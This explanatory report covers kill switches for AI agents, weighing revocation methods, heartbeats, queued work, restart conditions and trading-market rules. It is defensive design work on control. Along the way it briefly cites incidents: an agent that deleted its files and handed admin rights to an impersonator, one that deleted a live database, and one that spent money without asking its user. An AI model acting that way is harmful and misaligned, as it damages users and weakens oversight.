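A gateway that checks every call can refuse the agent's next one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, recommends such checks instead of one broad permission at the start. The bank is the last place to stop a payment, and it can do so whichever route the agent took. But it has to recognise the agent's requests, which is difficult if the agent logs in with an employee's password.

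AI systems that cause harm usually keep running. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents and retained 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80% of these, nobody stopped the system. In incidents involving agents where a stop was possible but did not happen, people lacked the technical means more often than the legal authority. These results are rough because reported incidents are not a representative sample.

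### Why revocation is slow

A company's login system usually issues a token, a digital pass that lists what its holder may do and until when. The token saves the bank from checking with the login system on every request, which would slow payments and make them fail whenever the login system did. The bank checks the token's signature and expiry time but often doesn't check whether the permission still exists, so the token can keep working until it expires, even if the company has revoked the permission.

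According to Deochake, access tokens under OAuth 2.0, a common standard for delegated access, usually last 15 to 60 minutes. In that time, the looping agent could spend between £720,000 and £2.88 million.

Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, compares this to a problem in computer processors. Several processor cores can hold copies of the same data, and when one core changes the data, the other copies become outdated. A token is likewise a copy of a permission as it stood when the login system issued the token. Parakhin derives an upper bound on the number of unauthorised actions after a revocation, depending on how the copy becomes invalid:

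| Method | Upper bound | Parakhin's simulation | Looping payments agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token expires | Rate × token lifetime | 6,000 | 120 payments (£48,000) with a 60-second token |
| The service checks at intervals | Rate × (network delay + interval) | 2,400 | 22 payments (£8,800) with a 1-second delay and a 10-second interval |
| The login system pushes the revocation to every service | Rate × network delay | 500 | 10 payments (£4,000) with a 5-second delay |
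| The credential is good for *n* uses | *n* | 50 | 5 payments (£2,000) with a five-use credential |

Parakhin simulated an agent that took 100 actions per tick, an abstract unit of time. Tokens lasted 60 ticks, a pushed revocation took 5 ticks to arrive, and the limited-use credential allowed 50 uses. The results matched the formulas exactly because the agent worked at a constant rate and every message arrived on time. The match confirms the arithmetic, but nobody has shown that a company's real systems would perform as well.

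The figures for the payments agent are worst cases. If the company revoked the 60-second token with 30 seconds left, the agent could make only 60 more payments. The £20,000 daily limit would also cap the loss, but a kill switch has to work even if the service that counts payments has failed.

### Credentials with a limited number of uses

An agent with a five-use credential has to request a new one after every five payments. If the company has revoked the agent's permission, the login system refuses the request. The agent can therefore make at most five payments after the revocation, however fast it works. The gateway or the bank should count the uses, because a faulty agent might miscount.

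The bound applies to each credential separately. If the payments agent had ten sub-agents, each with its own five-use credential, they could make 50 more payments and spend £20,000. Parakhin acknowledges that the bound limits the number of unauthorised actions and not their impact. A single use is enough to send £624,000, so the company still needs a limit on the amount per payment.

In another of Parakhin's scenarios, limited-use credentials had no clear advantage. A bank revoked the permission of a payment agent that had delegated work to others. On average, the agents took 14.9 unauthorised actions under pushed revocation, 29.9 with expiring tokens and 32.3 with 60-use credentials. Expiring tokens did well partly because they expired at tick 120, 20 ticks after the revocation. The agents also took only about one action every two ticks, so they were slow to use up their 60 actions.

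Parakhin advises against credentials limited only by time for agents that take more than about ten actions a second. This threshold is too crude for payments because it ignores their size. The looping agent takes only two actions a second, but each one costs £400.

A company can combine these methods by pushing each revocation and also issuing short-lived tokens, which limit the loss if the message never arrives.

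### The price in checks and outages

An agent has to renew its credentials more often if each one allows fewer uses. In Parakhin's model, the agent has to contact the login system for 2% of its actions if each credential allows 50 uses, 10% if it allows 10, and 20% if it allows 5.

An agent that pays 150 invoices a month would need 30 renewals at five uses each, which adds almost no delay. The same credential would noticeably slow an agent that looks up thousands of prices an hour. The company can therefore give agents long-lived credentials for reading and very limited ones for paying. The single-use grant from the approval example is the strictest version, with *n* = 1.

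The main drawback of short token lifetimes is that a login system outage stops more agents. If the system fails for five minutes, about 8% of agents with one-hour tokens will have to stop because they can't renew, compared with all agents with 60-second tokens. Suppliers can usually wait five minutes for payment, but a hospital may need longer-lived tokens or another way to renew them.

### Permissions that lapse unless renewed

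Deochake's own design ends permissions without a stop message. The coordinating agent sends a signed signal, called a heartbeat, every 10 seconds. Its sub-agents must attach a recent heartbeat to every request, and services refuse requests whose heartbeat is more than 30 seconds old. A service can check this with only its own clock and a stored key, even if it has lost contact with the company.

When the heartbeats stop, the sub-agents lose their permissions within 40 seconds, plus any difference between the clocks. If the looping agent's payments depended on heartbeats, it could make up to 80 more payments, worth £32,000 in total. This is eight times the loss under a revocation that arrives in 5 seconds. However, heartbeats also protect the company if the revocation never arrives.

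Deochake repeated the test with the five sub-agents, using heartbeats with a shorter time limit. After the coordinator died, the sub-agents made 48 calls in 12 seconds and none after that. In a larger group of 49 agents on four levels, killing the top agent cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds. Deochake also instructed one sub-agent to ignore authentication errors and carry on. It made ten more calls, all of which failed.

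Healthy agents also freeze after 40 seconds without heartbeats. In a simulation that lost 10% of heartbeats at random, services wrongly refused 0.15% of requests. Sending each heartbeat by two routes reduced this to 0.01%. Real failures often cause more wrong refusals, because a broken connection loses every heartbeat in a row. If a service's clock runs 30 seconds behind, the sub-agents can keep acting for up to 70 seconds.

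Heartbeats also show only that the sender is running. A coordinator that malfunctions without crashing would keep sending them and so keep its whole group active, so the company must be able to cut them off from outside the coordinator. Deochake keeps the signing key in secure hardware so that nobody can copy it and continue sending heartbeats after the coordinator has stopped.

*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar temporary permission, called a lease, for agents on large shared computers. Each machine counts its lease from when it sent the renewal request and subtracts a safety margin, so it always gives up its permission before the controllers treat the lease as expired. Without this precaution, the controllers could treat a machine as stopped while its agent was still acting.

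### Confirming that the agent has stopped

An agent may still be paying suppliers after the company's dashboard reports that its permission is gone. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide a revocation into six stages:

1. The login system records the revocation.
2. It queues a message about the revocation.
3. The receiving server acknowledges the message.
4. That server checks and stores the message.
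5. Every gateway confirms that it now refuses the agent.
6. No further action by the agent takes effect during a fixed period of observation.

The researchers built a system with two receiving servers, each responsible for four gateways, then blocked the connection between one server and its gateways. Both servers acknowledged and stored the revocation, but the four cut-off gateways still let through 112 of the agent's 225 test calls. All 112 changed a file or a database. The result was the same in all 60 repetitions because the researchers had assigned exactly 112 calls to those gateways. The test shows the effect of such a fault but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

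No software can detect this fault from the first four stages alone, because the records look the same whether or not the last connection works. Liu and colleagues compared three rules for declaring a revocation complete in eight test cases, only one of which was truly complete. The rule based on stage 4 was wrong in seven cases, and the rule based on the gateways' confirmations was wrong in five, for example because an action had already got through. The rule that required all six stages made no errors, but the researchers designed both the rule and the cases.

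Another test used an agent that could choose its next step. When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 more calls across 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. When the revocation did not reach them, the agent made 344 calls, which changed files or databases 145 times. Refusing an agent's calls can therefore also make it stop trying sooner.

If the looping agent's payments were spread evenly over eight gateways and four stayed open, the loop would still cost about £400 a second. The switch should therefore show how many gateways have confirmed the stop and name the others, so that staff can ask the bank to block them. Staff should also check the bank's ledger for new payments. These steps cover only the gateways on the company's list, so an unregistered one could remain open.

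### Active, suspended and retired

An active agent can commit actions within its mandate. Suspending the agent removes that power but keeps its identity, settings and memory, so that staff can investigate the fault and release the agent if it is healthy. Retiring an agent permanently removes its identity and all its permissions. The company should keep the logs, because an auditor may ask about the agent's payments years later.

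After a company revokes an agent's permission, some services still accept its requests for a period. Deochake calls such an agent a zombie. A dashboard should show it as "stopping" until the services confirm the revocation, because a clerk who reads "suspended" may leave while the agent can still act.

Suspending an agent is a poor way to retire it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, which publishes standards for online identity, warns that a revoked agent may keep its registration and its trusted connections to other systems. An attacker could later reactivate it. The paper recommends treating retirement like an employee's departure, with a fixed procedure that staff can verify. Deleting the agent from the company's central directory should also invalidate all its credentials.

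Suppose the company replaces its payments agent in March but suspends the old one instead of retiring it. In October an administrator restores a group of suspended accounts after an outage, and the old agent starts paying invoices that the new agent has already paid. Retiring the old agent in March would have prevented these duplicate payments.

### One agent, one type of action or the whole fleet

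A kill switch should disable only as much of the agent as the fault requires. Perez distinguishes hard stops, which revoke a system's identity and authorisations, from soft stops, which remove its permissions or tools. A soft stop on payments would let the looping agent keep reading invoices and answering suppliers' questions. That is enough if the fault is in the payment tool, but if someone has taken control of the agent, the company should stop everything the agent does.

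A stop can also apply only to actions that staff can't undo. In *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents*, reversible actions are always available, but an irreversible one requires a current lease and fails during a general halt. During such a halt, the payments agent could still draft a payment but not send it.

To stop one agent without affecting others, the company has to give each agent its own credential. If three agents share a key, revoking it stops all three. In Deochake's design, a coordinator can stop one sub-agent by withholding its heartbeats, while the others continue to work.

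A kill switch that cannot distinguish between users or agents has to stop more of them than necessary. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. According to Perez, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access worldwide on 1 July. Similarly, a company that doesn't record which of its agents use which model might have to stop all of them after a fault in one model.

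The company should prepare one command that stops every agent, including those that other departments or outside firms run. If staff had to find 200 separate switches, the agents could keep losing money during the search.

### Who may press the switch and who may release it

Giving many people access to a kill switch does not guarantee that anyone will use it. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Passengers passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The person on duty for an agent should therefore be explicitly responsible for stopping it, as well as permitted to do so.

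The switch also has to verify who is using it. In another case Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent did so, deleted its own files and gave the stranger its administrator rights. Stop orders should therefore go through a separate control panel with a secure login, not through the chat where the agent receives its tasks. Stopping an agent should never delete its files or transfer its rights.

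The agent must have no access to this panel, or a fault could lead it to release itself. Staff also need a way to stop the agent if the company's normal login system is down. The company could store an emergency credential offline and arrange with its bank which employees can order a block by telephone.

It should be easier to stop an agent than to release it. One person can stop the payments agent, but two people who know what caused the alarm should have to approve its release. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments, such as laws and companies' own frameworks, and found none that fully explains when a stopped system may resume. The company therefore has to write this rule itself, including who decides if the two people disagree.

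### Payment networks as an outside kill switch

All the stops described so far, except the bank's refusal, depend on the company that runs the agent. That company may be unresponsive, bankrupt or dishonest. Denton, who works on payments at the Bank of England, proposes in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* using payment networks as a stop that the company does not control. The proposal appeared on the Bank's staff blog and does not represent the Bank's policy.

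The proposal relies on the fact that most payments pass through a few companies, such as Visa, Stripe and the bank messaging network SWIFT. These companies can see and block payments, and governments already require many financial firms to do this to enforce sanctions and prevent money laundering. If they withdrew an agent's access, the agent could no longer pay anyone through them. Unlike a limit on a model's training, withdrawing access would be easy to reverse.

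Denton suggests registering the accounts and wallets that agents control, and limiting what they may buy and how much they may spend. Networks could flag unusual activity and prepare to deny service to agents in high-risk situations. Human customers would face no new restrictions. If the looping agent had a registered wallet with a cap of £20,000 a day, the network could enforce the cap even if the company's own check had failed.

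The network could apply separate rules only to registered agents. It could not apply them to an agent that logs in with a customer's password, and an operator who wants to avoid the rules would not register. The network would also miss small mistakes. Denton cites an OpenAI agent that spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking its user, an amount no network would flag as suspicious.

Agents can also hold cryptocurrency. Denton replies that most suppliers and workers still want ordinary money, so authorities can watch the exchanges where people convert cryptocurrency into it. But a check at an exchange comes after the transfer. In the Lobstar Wilde case, the agent had already given away its tokens when the recipient sold them.

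Blocking payments would not stop an agent from accepting contract terms or altering a patient's record, and the PocketOS agent deleted a live database without paying anyone. Denton therefore goes too far in claiming that AI systems without financial access cannot act at a meaningful scale.

The proposal would also give the networks, and the governments that supervise them, more power over the people who use agents. Denton draws on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who describe how the owner of a central network can watch what passes through it and cut off selected users. A government could use a switch built for faulty agents to cut off a protest group whose agent collects donations. A payment company could use it to block agents that compete with its own. The dispute over bank deposits shows how hard it can be to tell such a motive from a concern about security.

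Denton leaves open who should control the switch. A central bank could handle risks to financial stability, a consumer regulator could run the register, or a new authority could do both. Whoever controls it could limit misuse by publishing the grounds for a block, making each block expire unless someone independent renews it, and giving users a quick appeal. The appeal would have to come after the block, because an agent stuck in a loop would otherwise keep making payments during the appeal.

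## Work already under way, safe states and restarting

A stopped agent can still spend money through work that it handed over before the stop. Even if the bank and every gateway refuse its new requests, other systems may go on carrying out the earlier ones:

| What the agent left behind | Example | What can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Queued job | A payment file that waits for the next batch | Someone clears the queue, or the queue checks the permission again before sending |
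| Scheduled task | A payment due every Friday | Someone deletes the schedule |
| Delegated credential | A key that the agent passed to a sub-agent at another company | The service that accepts the key revokes it |
| Reservation | Money that a card issuer has set aside for a hotel booking | The hotel releases it, or it expires |
| Accepted request | A transfer that the bank is processing | Only the bank, and only before the commit point |

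Zhou and Zhang point out that withdrawing an approval may invalidate a message already waiting in a queue. If the queue checks permission only when a message arrives, it will send the message anyway.

### Why a confirmed cancellation is not enough

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a stop that appears to succeed. The software that manages an agent cancels the agent's task, receives a confirmation, then revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit. But the agent has already made a reservation with a provider and put a message in a queue. A worker, the program that carries out the queue's jobs, picks up the message and turns the reservation into a completed action, such as a payment.

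Shutting down the worker would prevent this, but it could halt jobs that other departments have authorised. Zhu and Wang, like *VERA*, allow a job to continue if it has another sufficient source of authority, but they require that source to formally replace the retired one first.

Zhu and Wang's remedy has four steps:

1. Retire the authority. The company's permission system marks it as ended and issues no new credentials or delegations under it.
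2. Block it at every service that can commit. Each bank, queue or record system refuses any action that relies on the retired authority.
3. Account for each item in transit. Every job, reservation and message needs a recorded end, such as "completed before the block", "refused" or "expired".
4. Report "stopped", "not stopped" or "unknown". The answer is "stopped" only if every block is in place and every item has a recorded end. A known open item means "not stopped", and missing evidence means "unknown", however long the company has waited.

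The first two steps don't happen at the same moment. If the bank accepts a payment after the company retires the authority but before the bank installs its block, the payment stands. The bank then has to provide a receipt showing that it accepted the payment before the block.

The third step must also cover messages between systems. The company's payment software may report an empty outgoing queue just before it sends a message, and the bank may report an empty incoming queue just before the message arrives. Both reports are accurate, but neither shows the payment in transit. Comparing the number of messages sent and received can also miss a problem, because a duplicate of one message can hide the loss of another. Each message therefore needs its own identifier.

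To test the remedy, Zhu and Wang ran a program that scheduled an action, confirmed its cancellation and then attempted the action anyway. The receiving service accepted the late action in both runs that used cancellation alone, and in the one run where the researchers had retired the authority without a block at the service. With the block in place, the service refused the action in all four runs, including one after a restart. The block is also the easiest step for a company to forget once its own dashboard shows a successful cancellation.

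All 17 test cases matched Zhu and Wang's predictions, but the actions were harmless records in a local system, with no real bank or other provider involved. They also argue that revoking a token or ending a process leaves the same gap, but they did not test this.

Some services offer no status check, no way to block an agent and no guaranteed expiry. The status of a job sent to such a service stays "unknown", because the company can't tell whether the service has dropped the job or will run it later. The company can still limit the damage, for example by moving money out of the account that the service draws on.

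Liu and colleagues add a fourth answer, "violated", for cases where an action still got through after a revocation. If the missing gateway later confirms the block, their monitor keeps the violation on record. Otherwise, staff who saw only the latest status might never look for the payment that got through.

Even a correct "stopped" status does not undo what the agent has already done. Zhu and Wang treat refunds and other compensating actions as separate work that needs its own authorisation, so the company must assign that work to a person or another system.

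### Delaying an action so that a stop can overtake it

If an action has to wait longer than a revocation takes to arrive, a revocation sent early enough will always stop it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example on a blockchain, which confirms transactions in batches called blocks. Alice lets her agent trade up to $50,000 at a time, but any trade above $10,000 must wait 64 blocks, or about 13 minutes. A revocation takes about 20 blocks to become final.

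Suppose the agent submits a $50,000 trade and Alice revokes its permission 5 blocks later. The revocation becomes final 25 blocks after the trade was submitted, so the system refuses the trade when it comes up for execution at 64 blocks. An attacker who can reorder waiting transactions cannot change this result. But if Alice waits 50 blocks to revoke permission, the revocation becomes final at about 70 blocks, and the trade may go through first.

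Alice therefore has about 44 blocks, or just under nine minutes, to notice the problem and act. Ramil and colleagues require the delay to exceed the revocation's travel time with some margin, but a small margin would help only an owner who reacted almost instantly. The more useful condition is:

delay > time to detect + time to decide + time for the revocation to arrive

If the company's payment software held each bank transfer for 30 minutes, all 1,560 of the loop's wrong payments would still be waiting when the stop took effect after 780 seconds. With a delay of 64 blocks (768 seconds), the payments from the first 12 seconds would already have gone out, at a cost of £9,600.

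The software has to check the agent's permission at the end of the hold. If it checks only at the start, all 1,560 payments will go out on schedule, because the agent still had permission when it requested them.

Ramil and colleagues apply the delay only to large trades. A similar threshold for supplier payments would exempt the loop's £400 payments, so the company should hold small payments too. A supplier who allows 30 days for payment will hardly notice a 30-minute delay. An agent that buys train tickets or orders urgent medicine cannot wait that long, and needs approval or tight limits instead. PocketOS's hosting company similarly added a delay before deletion to its older interface, though this helps only if someone notices the deletion in time.

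### When nobody knows whether a payment went through

A stop can also interrupt a payment between the request and the reply. The agent's next step can then determine whether someone is paid twice. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes a task in which an agent had to pay eight coworkers $200 each. The first payment, to Alex, went through but returned an error. In one run, the agent checked its past payments, found this one and paid the other seven people. In another, it started again and paid Alex twice. This emptied the user's Venmo balance, so the agent charged the last payment to the user's card. The task's scoring missed the duplicate because it checked only who had received money and whether each payment was $200.

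Suppose one of the supplier-payments agent's £400 requests times out just before the stop. The company should work through four steps.

**Hold.** Nobody sends the payment again, and the £400 stays reserved against the agent's daily limit. According to *When AI Agents Commit* (2026), neither a timeout nor a missing receipt justifies releasing a reservation. Keeping the reservation may delay other payments.

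The hold should also cover any backup payment provider, because a second provider would not recognise the first one's idempotency key and could pay the same invoice again. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) describes software that blocks any switch of supplier after an uncertain outcome and records which supplier to ask about it.

The company queries the bank about the payment, using the original idempotency key. If the bank finds a completed payment, the company knows the payment went through. If the bank finds nothing, the company still can't assume the payment failed. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) explains that the first request may still be on its way, or the bank's records may lag behind its payments. The company therefore needs the bank to guarantee a time after which the original request can no longer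 succeed. The expiry of the idempotency key doesn't provide that guarantee, and it makes a retry more dangerous because the bank may no longer recognise the second request as a duplicate.

**Reconcile.** Staff compare the bank's ledger with the company's accounts and the supplier's statement, then record one final outcome. If two programs do this at once, one can overwrite the other's outcome. *TrustBound* (2026) describes a case in which one program read a payment as unfinished and paused. A second program then recorded the final outcome, but the first resumed and applied the outdated status. The software should therefore reject any update that would replace a final outcome with an earlier status.

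**Retry or compensate.** The choice depends on what the company has found:

| Finding | Next step |
|---|---|
| One completed payment | Mark the invoice as paid |
| No payment, and the original request can no longer succeed | Release the reservation and, if the invoice is still due, pay it under a valid permission |
| Two completed payments | Ask the supplier for a refund or credit |
| No reliable answer | Keep the hold and contact the bank |

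*FinalityBench* (2026) points out that an agent can be right about how a payment will end and still lose the cost of the goods by acting before the outcome is final. Similarly, if a company asked for a refund while the second payment was still pending, the bank could reject that payment and the supplier could refund the only one that went through.

A retry should carry the original key, but the company should also compare the invoice itself. In an example from *Mnemosyne* (2026), an agent tries to charge a $250 hotel deposit again under a new key. The system refuses the charge or sends it for reconciliation, because the system has already paid that deposit or prepared to pay it.

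Payment protocols do not always enforce this. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found that the Agentic Commerce Protocol, another standard for purchases by agents, requires an idempotency key in one version of its interface but not in the version for the Model Context Protocol. In the paper's formal model, repeating a checkout without a key could produce a second payment and order.

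Some record changes are safer to repeat than others. If an agent sets a patient's daily dose to 5 mg twice, the dose is still 5 mg, but if it adds 5 mg twice, the patient may get too much. Even repeating an instruction to set the dose needs a check if time has passed, because a doctor may have changed the dose since the first attempt.

### When stopping does harm

Stopping an agent may harm people who had nothing to do with the fault. If a company stops its payroll agent on payday, employees may be unable to pay their rent. If an insurer stops an agent that approves scans, patients may wait for treatment that nobody disputes.

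A stop can also leave a record half finished. Suppose an agent is replacing one of a patient's blood-pressure drugs with another. If it is stopped after cancelling the old order but before entering the new one, the chart will show neither drug, although every entry in it is accurate. If both orders are in the same database, the software can make the two changes take effect together or not at all. If they are in separate systems, the agent's runtime should keep a list of unfinished tasks outside the agent, so that a nurse or doctor can complete them.

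The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that, at the February 2026 meeting, some members asked whether shutting off one system with a kill switch could impede payments across the financial system. The consortium brings together banks, technology companies and researchers to discuss AI in British finance. The minutes attribute the concern to members, not to the Bank, and give no case in which this has happened.

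Stopping an agent could cause wider disruption if other systems depend on it. Suppose a bank's agent screens every outgoing payment for fraud, and the payment system blocks any payment without a screening result. Stopping the agent would then prevent all the bank's customers from paying anyone, and the recipients might in turn lack the money for their own payments.

The same members discussed how agents may shorten the time available for decisions, which makes kill switches harder to use well. Anyone who has to stop an agent quickly has little time to find out what depends on it, so the agent's owner needs a list beforehand.

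### Failing closed, reduced service and manual service

Failing closed suits supplier invoices, but a service that people urgently need requires a fallback:

| Response | Where it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | Invoices and other actions that can wait | Late fees and harm to people who depend on the action |
| Reduced service | Wages and routine payments | Simple rules miss recent changes |
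| Manual service | Urgent or unusual cases | Too few trained staff |

For payroll, reduced service could mean paying everyone the same amount as last month. Someone should first remove employees who have left. If the correct pay for 200 employees differs from last month's by £100 on average, the company will have to settle £20,000 of differences later, but nobody goes without wages. The bank in the fraud-screening example could use fixed rules to allow small payments to established recipients and hold the rest.

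The fallback needs its own credential and route to the bank, or the kill switch will block it along with the agent. It should also have its own limits, because it will probably run with less monitoring than usual.

A clerk who takes five minutes to make each payment manually can make 96 in an eight-hour day. If the agent normally makes 2,000 a day, one clerk can handle less than 5% of them, so the company needs an order of priority. Wages and medical supplies might come first, followed by bills that carry penalties.

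These alternatives carry risks, but so does refusing everything. Liu and colleagues warn that counting only refused calls can hide the loss of legitimate service. A company that reports "no wrong payments since the stop" should also report how many correct payments it has failed to make.

### Conditions for restarting

A full queue of unpaid invoices puts pressure on a company to restart its agent quickly. It should first meet four conditions.

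The company must find the cause of the failure before it restores the agent's power to commit. The looping agent's runtime treated a timeout as a failed payment. Without a fix, the next network fault could again lose the company £800 a second. The company can test the fix by replaying the recorded requests against a copy of the payment service that moves no real money. If it can't find the cause, it can still let the agent draft payments for people to send.

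Before restarting the agent, the company must also reconcile the agent's earlier actions. Otherwise, the agent may treat an invoice as unpaid when the outcome of its payment is unknown, and pay it again. One disputed payment need not keep the agent offline for weeks, as long as the rule check blocks further payment of that invoice.

A restarted agent needs new permissions, because reactivating the old ones could restart work that the original fault created. If the loop's 1,560 payments were still in the queue, the check at the end of the hold would find the old permission valid again and release them all. Under Zhu and Wang's design, a retired authority never becomes valid again. The restarted agent would get a new one, and services would keep refusing jobs that relied on the old one. The company should still clear the queue and grant only the permissions that the agent needs.

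Finally, someone other than the person who runs the agent should release it. The person who runs it may have a backlog to clear, or may have caused the fault by mistake. If two people must approve the release, at least one of them should have no responsibility for the agent's output. That person needs to see the evidence for the other three conditions, including any service whose status is still "unknown".

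The company can then restart the agent with lower limits and raise them as it completes payments correctly. The agent should work through the backlog of invoices at its normal speed, starting with the most urgent. If it tries to clear a week of invoices in an hour, the monitor may wrongly flag the activity as another loop, or staff may ignore a real alarm because they expect a busy day.

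## Trading kill switches and the rules for AI agents

Stock markets dealt with runaway software long before companies gave AI agents access to bank accounts. US law makes brokers check automated orders before they reach an exchange, and European law also requires trading firms to be able to cancel all open orders at once. Fewer rules apply directly to AI agents, and most of those are voluntary or not yet in force.

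### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 a software fault cost Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares, more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's router split each customer order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. The router's servers still had an old feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had once counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

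In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting started Power Peg, which no longer detected when an order was complete and kept sending more orders. Another part of Knight's system had recorded the orders as filled, but the router never received this information. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares that it had to buy back.

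Knight could have found the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Senior staff noticed a large position building up as soon as the market opened, so detection was quicker than in the supplier-payments example. They spent most of the 45 minutes trying to work out what to do. Their monitoring screen did not show the limits, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly see where the new ones came from.

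Knight had no procedure for such an incident and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which started Power Peg on those as well. They should have disconnected the router before looking for the fault.

A working limit would have made their decision much less important. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the router. If the unwanted positions grew at a constant rate to their final $6.65 billion, they passed $2 million in less than a second.

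### Checks before an order reaches the market

Knight was already subject to SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires a broker to have controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital limits, for each customer and for the firm as a whole. The controls must also reject orders that have an unreasonable price or size or appear to be duplicates. The broker must keep direct control of its financial checks and review all the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

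The rule does not mention a kill switch. It relies mainly on stopping bad orders in advance.

Knight's staff had reviewed its controls in 2011 and concluded that they complied. The SEC found that the staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A few months later, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because one trading desk used test data in the live market. The firm fixed that desk's system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

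Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, so the risk of such a loss gave firms a much stronger financial reason to prevent the fault than the penalty did.

### The European kill function

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which has applied since January 2018, is more explicit about stopping. Article 12 requires a firm that uses trading algorithms to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, at every trading venue it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order.

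This power would not have been enough for Knight, because cancelling open orders does not reverse completed trades, and a faulty algorithm can send new orders a moment later. The regulation therefore also requires firms to limit how many times an algorithm can repeat a strategy. When the algorithm reaches the limit, the system must switch off automatically and stay off until a designated employee switches it back on.

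The firm also needs a plan for shutting down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and another way to manage the orders and positions left behind. It must test this plan every year. Compliance staff must at all times have access to the kill function or be able to reach someone who does.

Under Article 16, the trader in charge of the algorithm and a separate risk team must both monitor trading in real time. The risk team must not report to that trader and must be able to challenge them. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. The firm must also regularly test whether the right people can reach one another in an emergency, including outside trading hours.

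Each year the firm must also assess its algorithms, its controls and its compliance with the law. The risk team writes a report, which internal auditors check and senior managers approve. The firm must correct any deficiencies. The assessment includes a test of whether the firm's systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

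The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published guidance on these rules in February 2026. The ESMA (2026) announcement describes it as non-binding, but national supervisors can use it when they inspect firms.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks. A hard block stops an order. A trader may not override it, even with someone else's consent, unless the firm first reviews the limit. A soft block warns the trader, who can still continue. Firms must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends soft blocks.

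The briefing also covers the kind of fault that caused Knight's losses. When an algorithm splits a large order into smaller ones, the firm should check their total against the original order, as well as checking each one, so that the algorithm cannot keep sending orders in a loop. The cumulative limit on the supplier-payments agent works in the same way.

A series of small adjustments to an AI system can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. ESMA suggests that firms consider new tests after they retrain a machine-learning component or change the logic of a kill switch. A firm that uses an outside supplier's algorithm should also be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent, and a company that rents an AI agent needs the same right in its contract.

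Britain kept its own version of the regulation after leaving the EU. In the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) Handbook, the current version of the article on yearly self-assessment is dated 23 October 2025. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys lists an effective kill switch among the British requirements. According to CMS's *FCA* (2026), an FCA review found that most of the firms it examined understood their duties, but the quality of their controls varied significantly.

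### What carries over to AI agents

Most of the European requirements have a close equivalent for an agent that pays suppliers:

| Rule for trading firms | Equivalent for the payments agent |
|---|---|
| Identify the algorithm and person behind each order | Attach the agent's identity and mandate to every payment |
| Switch off an algorithm after a set number of repetitions | Suspend the agent after 50 automatic payments until an authorised employee releases it |
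| Raise an alert within five seconds | Compare payments with the mandate and the bank's ledger continuously |
| Have an independent team monitor trading | Have someone outside the accounts team monitor payments |
| Test systems at twice their busiest volume | Test the limits and the kill switch at twice the agent's highest speed |

A five-second alert would cut the looping agent's loss from £624,000 to £148,000, even if the company still took 180 seconds to decide what to do and stop the agent. But the monitor must first detect the problem, and a duplicate payment to a real supplier is harder to detect than an order far from the market price. Switching the agent off after 50 payments needs no alert and has the same effect here as the £20,000 daily limit.

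The power to cancel everything at once is much harder to copy for AI agents. An open order is recorded in an exchange's order book in a standard form, under the firm's own identity, and has not yet led to a trade, so the firm can cancel thousands of orders with one type of message.

Contracts have no central order book, so a company has to withdraw its agent's offers supplier by supplier. No one can centrally cancel the treatment that followed a wrong diagnosis, either.

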